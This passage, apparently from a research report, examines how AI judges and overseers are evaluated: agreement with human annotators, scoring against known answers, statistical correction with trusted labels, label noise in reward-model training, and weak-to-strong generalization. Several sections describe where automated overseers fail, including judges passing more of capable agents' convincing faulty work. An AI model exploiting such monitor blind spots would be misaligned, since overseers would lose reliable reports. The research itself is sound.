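Sometimes the question itself causes the disagreement. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested how well AI systems and simpler methods propose research questions in astronomy from papers published before a cutoff date. An AI judge then read the abstracts of later papers and decided whether each question had since been answered, partly addressed, asked again but left open, or ignored. To check the judge, a non-expert and a professional annotation team separately labelled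 90 of the questions, and Mao ran four more AI judges on the same 90.

| Pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| AI judges and professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| AI judges and non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

With 90 items, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the judges' slightly higher agreement with the professionals means little. The gap between 0.17 and 0.60 is too large to be due to chance. A developer who compared only the two newest AI judges with each other would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were.

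*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 42 AI judges in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66 percent of the human level. Most of the gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Combining several judges didn't help, because the combined judgement moved towards what the judges had in common. A panel of AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

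Mao attributes the disagreement more to the labels than to the readers. The instructions didn't specify how much progress counts as "substantially" answering a question, and the non-expert marked 9 questions as ignored where the professionals marked 24. A judge that matched this spread would mostly reproduce the confusion in the instructions.

The share of questions that a system got "answered" means little unless one knows who did the judging, but comparisons between systems under the same judge are more stable. Mao repeated four comparisons with three OpenAI judges. Two came out the same way every time. In the other two, no judge reversed the order, but at least one gave both systems a score of zero. This is only moderate evidence, because the judges could all favour the same style of question. Mao also ran a check that needed no human labels, pairing questions with papers retrieved for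 different questions. The share that the original judge counted as addressed or asked again fell from 74 to 20 percent. The judge was evidently responding to more than the general topic, though it still gave credit for irrelevant papers one time in five.

### Telling error from legitimate difference

Nobody wants an overseer to imitate how often tired people misread a comment. The obvious way to detect slips is to ask the same person twice. Suppose two raters disagree on 30 percent of yes-or-no items, and each contradicts their own earlier answer on 10 percent. Two people with identical views who slipped that often would also disagree on 10 percent. If *s* is the share of items on which the raters' settled views differ, and slips are independent and equally likely on every item, then

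0.30 = 0.90 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s)

This gives an *s* of 0.25, so the raters really hold different views on a quarter of the items. If each rater contradicted themselves 30 percent of the time, *s* would be 0 and slips would explain all of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend repeat grading for HealthBench. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined atypical breast tissue repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

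Researchers can also ask raters about the parts of a judgement. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people compared AI answers on separate attributes and picked an overall winner. Pairs of raters agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 attribute comparisons but on only 246 of 396 winners. They mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently, which is a good sign that their disagreement was legitimate. The study classed 21 of its 23 cases as disagreements, so people probably agree on the winner more often in ordinary work.

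Reviewing the reasons for a verdict is less informative. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias, annotators who had disagreed with an AI judge often accepted its label after seeing its reasons. They may have recognised a second reasonable answer, corrected a mistake, or been persuaded by a fluent explanation.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that divides the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's bias, passing circumstances, and how the individual annotator relates to the item. It also includes a test of whether one shared truth or many individual ones fits the task better.

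None of these methods can prove that a difference in judgement is legitimate. A physician who has misremembered a safe dose will give the same wrong verdict twice and defend it with reasons. A developer has to find out the correct dose to settle a question like that.

### How well AI judges predict disagreement

To reproduce people's range of views, an overseer has to be able to tell which items divide them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tested this on summaries, using a statistical model that separates a summary's quality from how hard it is to judge. AI judges with at least 7 billion parameters agreed somewhat with people about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.41), but hardly at all about which were hard to judge (0.04). In a check that changed the make-up of the human panel, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.09.

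Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help models predict human disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 set-ups across three tasks. The kind of reasoning that models learn from problems with checkable answers made them worse at this, perhaps because such training rewards settling on one answer. Prompting models trained on human feedback to reason step by step made them better at it. Training on people's full range of ratings also helps. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) finds that this training matches the range more closely than adjusting a model's internal states does, though it changes far more of the model.

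Other results are more favourable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that AI models disagree with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that divide people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were uncertain about the same kinds of question as human annotators. So disagreement among several models may be a useful signal that a person should look at an item, but it doesn't show how many people would take each side or who they would be.

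Tests on disputed items can also make a judge look better than it is. He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo matched the consensus on the most disputed code summaries better than individual raters did. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and identified disputed summaries by how much the other two raters disagreed. The human's lead, measured as a difference in chance-corrected agreement, was 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. Raters are bound to agree poorly on items chosen because they disagreed about them, so almost any outsider will look good by comparison.

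### Turning a spread into a reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs one score for each answer. Suppose ten people rate two chatbot replies out of 10. All ten give the cautious reply a 6, while five give the blunt reply a 10 and five give it a 3. The blunt reply has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. The replies tie if each person votes for the one they rated higher. The cautious reply wins if the developer wants to avoid serving anyone badly. Critics can fairly say that matching the spread only postpones choosing whose view should prevail.

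Postponing the choice of a rule for combining ratings still has some value, because a developer who keeps the individual ratings can change the rule without paying for new ones. An ordinary reward model keeps part of this information. If 60 percent of people prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.41 points, compared with 2.94 points if 95 percent prefer it. But reinforcement learning favours the higher score either way, and without a constraint, the trained model would eventually give everyone the reply that 40 percent liked less.

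Another option is to give disputed items less weight, as He et al. do in a single score for comparing AI judges. On one measure of how well messages explain code changes, half of the messages are disputed, but they get only 17 percent of the weight. This is sensible if the disagreement is noise. But if people differ for good reasons, the score gives the least weight to the items where it matters most whose view the judge applies.

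An overseer that only advises doesn't face this problem. It can tell a moderator that about four in ten readers would probably find the joke offensive, and which readers those are likely to be, then leave the decision to them.

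## The case for testing against the truth instead of people

In the earlier example, AI judges that avoided more of the annotator Ann's mistakes agreed with her less often, so ranking them by agreement reversed their order by accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every system being ranked is right wherever the reference is right. Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so a flawed reference usually distorts the ranking without fully reversing it.

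When an AI overseer and a human labeler disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in most of their disagreements. While the overseer is less accurate than the people who supplied the labels, most disagreements are its mistakes, and counting them gives a fair idea of how good it is. Once it becomes more accurate than they are, most disagreements are their mistakes. Some people conclude that developers should score overseers against the correct answer rather than on whether they match a person.

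### When the experts' answers are wrong

In physics, for example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with a typical problem taking a world expert about a day to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the researchers at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. Consulting the experts revealed subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in every one of these cases the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra was solving problems, not overseeing anyone, but an AI judge that reached the same answers would have lost marks in the same way. Choosing better experts would hardly have helped, since these were already leading specialists.

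In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks, correct the grading, and repair or remove faulty questions. The table shows the effect on the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
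| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. Some of the rest came from crude grading software. For example, PHYBench's grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The corrections moved GPT-5.6 Sol's PHYBench score from the lowest of the three models tested to narrowly the highest.

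Both teams mainly rechecked answers that had been marked wrong. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks it, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Removing questions can also raise a score, but it explains little of the largest increase, which was on PRISM-Physics. Even if every correct answer had come from the 74 questions that were kept, removing the others would have raised the score from 13 to only about 18 percent.

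The corrected answers still come from people, but a physicist can redo a calculation and find that the answer key was wrong. People who prefer the friendlier of two chatbot replies have no similar way to check their preference.

### Where correct answers come from

The easiest way to test a judge against the truth is to use problems with known answers, such as exam questions and programming exercises. But the answers can leak into training data, and a judge trained on them will look more accurate than it is on new work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this benchmark, a set of 500 real software problems, is increasingly contaminated.

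Developers can also plant errors. Suppose a company takes 200 code changes it trusts and adds a security hole to 100 of them. If the overseer flags 85 of the altered changes and 10 of the others, it has caught 85 percent of the planted holes, with 10 apparent false alarms. This works for essays and scientific papers too, because the developer needs to know only what was inserted. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones people make naturally. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real holes the company missed, so someone should check them.

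Formal checking doesn't need to be compared with human review. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write out a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Lean does an overseer's job, though it isn't an AI system, and how often it agrees with a typical referee is irrelevant. Chandra and colleagues' examples of problems that AI agents have solved include the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether equations for the flow of fluids can break down, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the way connections spread through a random network. Both solutions have formal proofs.

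People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Programmers have the same problem when they prove that software meets a written specification, since the specification may leave out something important.

The last source is what happens after the overseer's decision. For example, Meta counted how often engineers reversed code changes that RADAR had merged. Outcomes take time, and they usually exist only for work that the overseer accepted. To learn whether rejected changes would have worked, a company has to let some of them through, which is sensible only where a mistake would do little harm.

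### JudgeBench

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges against known answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't easily choose by style. The judge sees each of the 350 pairs twice, in opposite orders, and gets no credit for a pair if its two choices conflict.

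GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6 percent of pairs, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, did so in 80.9 percent. When Norman and colleagues ran the benchmark in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6 percent. GPT-4o scored 66.7 percent in their tests, ten points more than in the original, so different scoring probably accounts for some of the rise. But GPT-4o and Gemini were compared in the same set of tests, so most of the 30-point gap between them must be real progress.

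Tests against human preferences barely show that progress. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with the experts between 79 and 85 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 84.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9 percent, so a developer would have thought them about equally good. On JudgeBench, Llama scored 66.4 percent and Gemini scored 96.4 percent. Correctness may matter less often in MT-Bench's questions, but a developer who needs a judge to catch wrong answers would learn almost nothing from the MT-Bench results.

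Tan and colleagues also asked whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 percent of the underlying questions and judged 64.3 percent of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent and judged 56.6 percent correctly. The results varied by subject. GPT-4o judged 75.0 percent of the maths pairs correctly but solved only 58.9 percent of the maths problems, while Claude solved 88.1 percent of the coding problems but judged only 64.3 percent of the coding pairs correctly.

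These totals suggest that a judge will often be unreliable on questions it can't solve itself, which is where a developer most needs an overseer. They don't prove it, because they don't show how the judge did on those particular questions. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with avoids the problem, but only where somebody already has one.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few trusted labels

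A developer who can't find the correct answer for every item may be able to find it for some. Suppose an AI judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 outputs. Experts check a random sample of 200, and pass 71 percent of them. The judge passed 82 percent of the same 200, so it is too lenient by about 11 points. The developer subtracts this from the judge's overall figure:

corrected pass rate = 80 + (71 − 82) = 69 percent

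Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, but its precision depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed. The experts' 200 labels alone give an estimate of 71 percent, with a margin of error of 6.3 points. If the judge wrongly passed 22 of those 200 outputs and made no other mistakes, the corrected estimate has a margin of 4.4 points. If the judge wrongly passed 32 and wrongly failed 10, the corrected estimate is still 69 percent, but its margin is 6.2 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts is barely more precise than using the experts' labels alone.

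A refinement gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match the experts' poorly, so the estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. Neither version can correct a mistake the experts make throughout the sample, so the corrected figure will contain it too.

### Why the savings are limited

Dorner and colleagues proved that such methods can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge supplies. The theorem also assumes that the verdicts are correct at least half the time, scores are pass/fail, items are sampled at random, and the method is right on average.

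The proof has two steps. The first shows that the savings depend on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited AI verdicts, each trusted label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be.

The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. An equally accurate judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the developer, the judge catches all 100 of the model's wrong answers, and its own mistakes are all false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, and only half of them are wrong. That makes ρ² about 0.44, so each trusted label is as useful as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy,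 that 1.8 rises toward 2, but half of the judge's flags are still false alarms.

A judge helps much less if it also misses the model's mistakes. If the questions are yes-or-no and the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others, then the judge makes every mistake the model makes and so can't catch any of them. In that case, each trusted label combined with the judge is as useful as at most 1.125 trusted labels alone.

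Actual savings are usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as judges on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The savings factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. In earlier studies they reviewed, adding AI verdicts rarely helped more than collecting 50 percent more labels would have.

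The limit loosens if the judge is better at judging than the model is at the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each trusted label worth up to four labels. This could happen where checking is easier than solving, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialist judge. On JudgeBench, a reward model built from the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the original model as a judge. Some of that gain may come from the fact that a reward model scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers can't change its verdict.

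Other methods accept a little bias in return for more precision, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and keeps those error rates within a range that the trusted labels make plausible. The best version of this method reduced the average squared error by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative, which would need roughly 1.4 times as many labels to achieve the same improvement. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

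### Using last year's correction

It is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for the next model. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of an old coding agent's correct work and 30 percent of its faulty work. If the agent is right 70 percent of the time, the judge passes 72 percent. A new agent is also right 70 percent of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge passes 40 percent of them, which raises the overall pass rate to 75 percent. The usual correction, with the old error rates, is

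(pass rate − share of faulty work passed) / (share of correct work passed − share of faulty work passed)

For the new agent this gives (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 75 percent. The judge's raw verdicts showed a false improvement of 3 points, and the correction increased it to 5 points.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this problem in real comparisons. Li had three AI judges assess software fixes by 35 coding agents and checked the verdicts against the results of each project's tests. The judges passed a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents. Reusing an older version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from noise in the estimated rates, which the division also magnifies.

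Fresh labels avoid the bias, but the judge then saves little work. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5 percent, about as much as labelling eight or nine more tasks would.

### What a correct answer leaves out

Much of what overseers judge has no answer to check against. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has decided which question is worth asking. In their experience, AI agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Testing a judge on calculations won't show whether it can tell an important research proposal from a dull one.

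Even where a test exists, work that passes it may not satisfy experts. SWE-bench Verified counts a software problem as solved if the project's tests pass. Four maintainers, who decide which code enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems from three of the benchmark's projects. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the 265 fixes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some of the code was badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem. The fixes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

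The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. An overseer that approved all 47 would have disagreed with these maintainers on about a third of the fixes. So the tests miss things that matter to maintainers, but an individual maintainer's verdict is a poor substitute for ground truth.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject a different solution that works equally well. In a case Li describes, it is less clear whether the test or the judge was wrong. On simulated customer-service tasks, the automatic score put one AI agent nine points ahead of another, but an AI judge reversed the order because it penalised a procedural habit that the score did not measure. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the company cares about that habit.

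A test against the truth also doesn't determine how much accuracy is enough. The overseer that caught 85 of 100 planted security holes might be a great improvement at a company whose reviewers catch 60, but worse than the reviewers at a company where they catch 95. The developer can measure how many the reviewers catch by giving them the same 200 code changes. It still has to choose between the typical reviewer and the best one as the standard, but the reviewers' mistakes now count against them instead of against the overseer.

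## Whether annotators' mistakes cancel out in training

Suppose a company trains a reward model on comparisons by contractors who pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are random, the reward model can become much more accurate than any of them, because it learns from thousands of similar comparisons and the mistakes cancel out. Paying for experts who are right 90 percent of the time would then mainly reduce the number of labels the company needs. If the contractors' mistakes follow a pattern, the reward model will learn the pattern, and more labels of the same kind won't help.

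### What random mistakes cost

Say that 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators record the opposite of what they think 30 percent of the time, through tiredness or slips. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records it wrongly. If *p* is the true share who prefer A and *e* is the flip rate, the share of labels favouring A is

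p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

In the example this gives 62 percent, so A's lead has shrunk but A is still ahead. A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half, because the formula gives more than 50 percent exactly when *p* is more than 50 percent. At a flip rate of one half it always gives 50 percent, so the labels contain no information, and above one half the order reverses.

Random flips therefore cost labels rather than accuracy. They multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, which in the example cuts it from 30 points to 12. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so finding the right order takes roughly

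1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. That is 6.25 times as many at a flip rate of 30 percent, and somewhat more where people mostly agree. At 10 percent it is about 1.6 times. A label from a contractor who flips 30 percent is thus worth a quarter of a label from an expert who flips 10 percent, and the contractor is the better buy if the expert charges more than four times as much.

Low agreement between annotators can take surprisingly few extra labels to overcome. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the labellers disagreed only because of random mistakes, each of them got about 16 percent of labels wrong, and OpenAI needed only 2.2 times as many labels as it would have needed from perfect labellers. But the labellers would also have agreed 72.6 percent of the time if they had all been right on 45 percent of the comparisons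 and guessed on the rest. In that case, a reward model could learn nothing about the comparisons on which they guessed, however many labels OpenAI collected.

Flips also shrink the gaps between scores. With 30 percent flips, A's lead over B under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 points to 0.49. Even an answer that everyone prefers wins only 70 percent of its comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but its scores distinguish slight improvements from huge ones much less clearly.

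A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the unflipped labels would have produced. According to the book, most real annotation noise is between 5 and 20 percent. The correction assumes that the flip rate is the same for every comparison, which is rarely true of human annotators.

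### Mistakes that more data makes worse

Now suppose the experts make no random mistakes but share one weakness. On a tenth of comparisons, the wrong answer sounds confident and the right one sounds hesitant, and the experts always choose the confident one. So the experts are right 90 percent of the time, and the contractors are right 70 percent of the time. The table shows how often the majority label is right when a developer pools labels on similar comparisons.

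| Labels pooled | Contractors with random mistakes | Experts who are always wrong on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% |
| 11 | 92% | 90% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |

Training a reward model on many similar comparisons has much the same effect as taking a vote among the annotators. With enough data, the model will do better with the less accurate annotators than with the experts. More labels from the experts would only strengthen its preference for the wrong answers they unanimously choose, because training keeps widening the score gap in favor of an answer that always wins.

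This depends on whether the reward model can recognise that tenth of the comparisons. If nothing in the text set them apart, the model could not learn an exception for them, and the experts' mistakes would act like random flips.

Real annotators usually fall between these two cases, because their mistakes cluster on hard items. Suppose they flip 5 percent of the labels on the easy four-fifths of comparisons and 50 percent on the hard fifth, for an average of 14 percent. If those flips were spread evenly, about twice as many labels would make up for them. But because they are concentrated, the reward model can learn nothing from the labels on the hard fifth. If annotators flip 60 percent of the labels there, the average rises only to 16 percent, but the reward model learns to prefer the worse response on those comparisons. The average error rate therefore can't show whether mistakes will cancel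 out.

### Experiments with artificial flips

Researchers usually test reward models by corrupting labels themselves, so they know which ones are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are now small and dated. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

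With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that guesses is right half the time. A model that falls from 75 to 67.5 percent has kept 90 percent of its accuracy but lost 30 percent of its advantage over guessing. The models' forecasts also moved towards 50 percent, as the formula for random flips predicts. This change has little effect on accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher, but the size of the gap between the scores also affects a language model in training.

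In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used richer labels. Annotators had rated pairs of answers on a seven-level scale, from one answer being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. The researchers corrupted some of these ratings, either replacing them with random ones or shifting them by one level. They then trained a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The table gives the average scores.

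| Ratings altered | Replaced at random | Shifted by one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The random column fits the 2024 results. Three of the seven rating levels favour the right answer, so replacing 75 percent of the ratings with random ones reverses only about 32 percent of the preferences. The reward model kept 86 percent of its clean score, well within the range that Shen and colleagues found when 30 percent of preferences were reversed.

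In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, each rating was as likely to move up one level as down, so the shifts had no overall direction, although the researchers call them systematic and conclude that their method absorbs systematic bias. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference. At most it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. The experiment is good evidence that annotators needn't be precise about how much better an answer is, but almost no evidence about annotators who all err in the same direction.

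Random ratings lowered scores on reasoning and difficult chat comparisons more than on safety comparisons. With half the ratings replaced, RewardBench scores fell from 80.4 to 61.9 percent on reasoning, from 72.8 to 63.6 percent on difficult chat, and from 89.7 to 87.8 percent on safety. Part of the drop in reasoning was probably chance, since that score was higher, at 72.4 percent, with three-quarters of the ratings replaced.

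### Experiments with real mistakes

Human errors look more damaging when researchers compare them with corrected labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a model earns a reward for matching a known answer. They took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that should answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they corrected 372 items, or 62 percent. They then trained five models on both the original and the corrected items, and accuracy was 5 to 12 percent lower with the originals.

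In Zhu and Kang's maths experiments, the model attempted each question 16 times in each of three passes through the data. If a grader misjudged single attempts at random, many of those errors would cancel. But a wrong answer in the key distorts the reward in the same way for all 48 attempts, so an annotator's random mistake becomes a systematic error for that question. This helps explain the damage that wrong answers do in training.

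Earlier researchers had reported that models learned maths nearly as well from entirely wrong answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were right. A model trained only on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 percent lower on a standard maths test than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also tried several methods meant to make training robust to noise, but none did noticeably better than the basic algorithm when half of the answers were wrong.

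These results concern answer keys, and errors in preference labels may do less harm. A wrong key gives no reward to any correct attempt, while a reward model can still learn from similar pairs that other people labelled correctly. Accuracy in the maths experiments also fell by only 1.5 percent with 10 percent noise in the answer keys.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the effects of flipping preference labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset at random and flipping them according to answer length, which biases the data towards shorter answers. Once the researchers had flipped 20 percent of the labels by length, a method designed to model label noise did worse than plain DPO. Correcting for random mistakes can evidently make results worse when the mistakes follow a pattern.

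### How noisy public datasets are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in five widely used preference datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
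| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two high figures are hard to take literally. If 47.8 percent of SHP's labels were random flips, its 355,456 labels would contain about as much information as 700 perfect ones. Pan and colleagues use scores for single answers instead of pairs, which may inflate the estimates. A good answer that lost to a better one is labelled "rejected", which looks like a mistake when the answer is scored alone. Some flagged labels may also be minority opinions. HH-RLHF is probably noisier than most, though. When Shen and colleagues added flips to their four datasets, predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF were among the quickest to move towards 50 percent.

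The low figures don't prove that the labels are accurate, because a program of this kind finds labels that break the pattern in the rest of the data. If every annotator preferred the longer answer, a model trained on their labels would predict the same preference, and the program would be unlikely to flag them. Pan and colleagues use a similar idea in their training method, which ignores labels that conflict with those on similar answers. They acknowledge that it may fail when mistakes resemble a genuine pattern. So the mistakes that are easiest to find and remove are mostly the ones that would have cancelled out anyway.

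### Students that outperform their teachers

A separate line of research asks how much a capable model can learn from a worse one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak AI model in place of the human annotators:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
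4. Compare the student with the teacher, and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found that a student model at the level of GPT-4 could outperform the GPT-2-level teacher whose labels it was trained on. It recovered a substantial part of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve with correct labels. If the same holds when the teachers are people, an overseer could surpass its annotators even when their mistakes aren't purely random.

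Suppose a person marks handwritten essays, and an AI judge learns from the marks but sees only typed copies. The marker is too generous to neat handwriting and to long essays. Handwriting contributes 4 to the marker's average squared error and length contributes 1. Assume that handwriting, length and essay quality are unrelated to one another. The judge can't see the handwriting, so those errors cancel over enough essays, but it does learn to overrate long essays. Its average squared error is therefore 1, compared with the marker's 5.

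Researchers call the average squared difference between the judge's marks and the marker's the misfit. Here it is 4, the part of the marks that the judge didn't reproduce:

judge's error = marker's error − misfit = 5 − 4 = 1

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, which measures how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels. The proof assumes that errors are squared, that the student is the closest available fit to the teacher's labels, that a blend of any two available students is also available, and that one available student is always right. If no available student is always right, or if there are few labels, extra error terms weaken the guarantee. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and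 Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, where the answer is a category instead of a number.

It would be a mistake to read this as saying that disagreement with the teacher is good in itself, since a badly trained judge disagrees with its markers too. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumption about blends and make the exception explicit:

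student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + leftover

The leftover is zero when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that might have produced that student, which means the student has averaged away what was accidental about its particular teacher. A student that disagrees with its teacher for worse reasons has a large leftover, which can cancel the whole gain.

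### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Suppose a second marker ignores handwriting but overrates long essays more than the first does, with an average squared error of 3. This marker is more accurate than the first, whose error is 5. But a judge that learns from the second marker also has an error of 3, because it can see everything that misleads that marker. If it had learned from the first marker, its error would have been 1.

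In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a general form of this for simple linear learners. A teacher's value to the student depends on the part of its error that the student can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but a student trained on the first set ends up with an error of 3 and a student trained on the second with an error of 6. The second student does worse than its teachers because it copies most of their errors and has limits of its own. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did.

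All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, and a large language model is far from a linear learner. That difference probably makes the problem worse for an AI overseer, because a language model can pick up almost anything that shows in a text, including its length, tone and confidence. Few of the annotators' habits will be invisible to it the way handwriting was to the essay judge.

A developer also can't find the best teacher from the teachers' labels alone. Li and Cai construct two situations that produce the same labels, but the student should put more weight on one teacher in the first and on the other teacher in the second. The developer needs some trusted labels to tell which teacher is better. The number needed depends on how many teachers the developer is choosing among and how noisy the trusted labels are, not on the size of the student, so comparing a few groups of annotators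 should be affordable.

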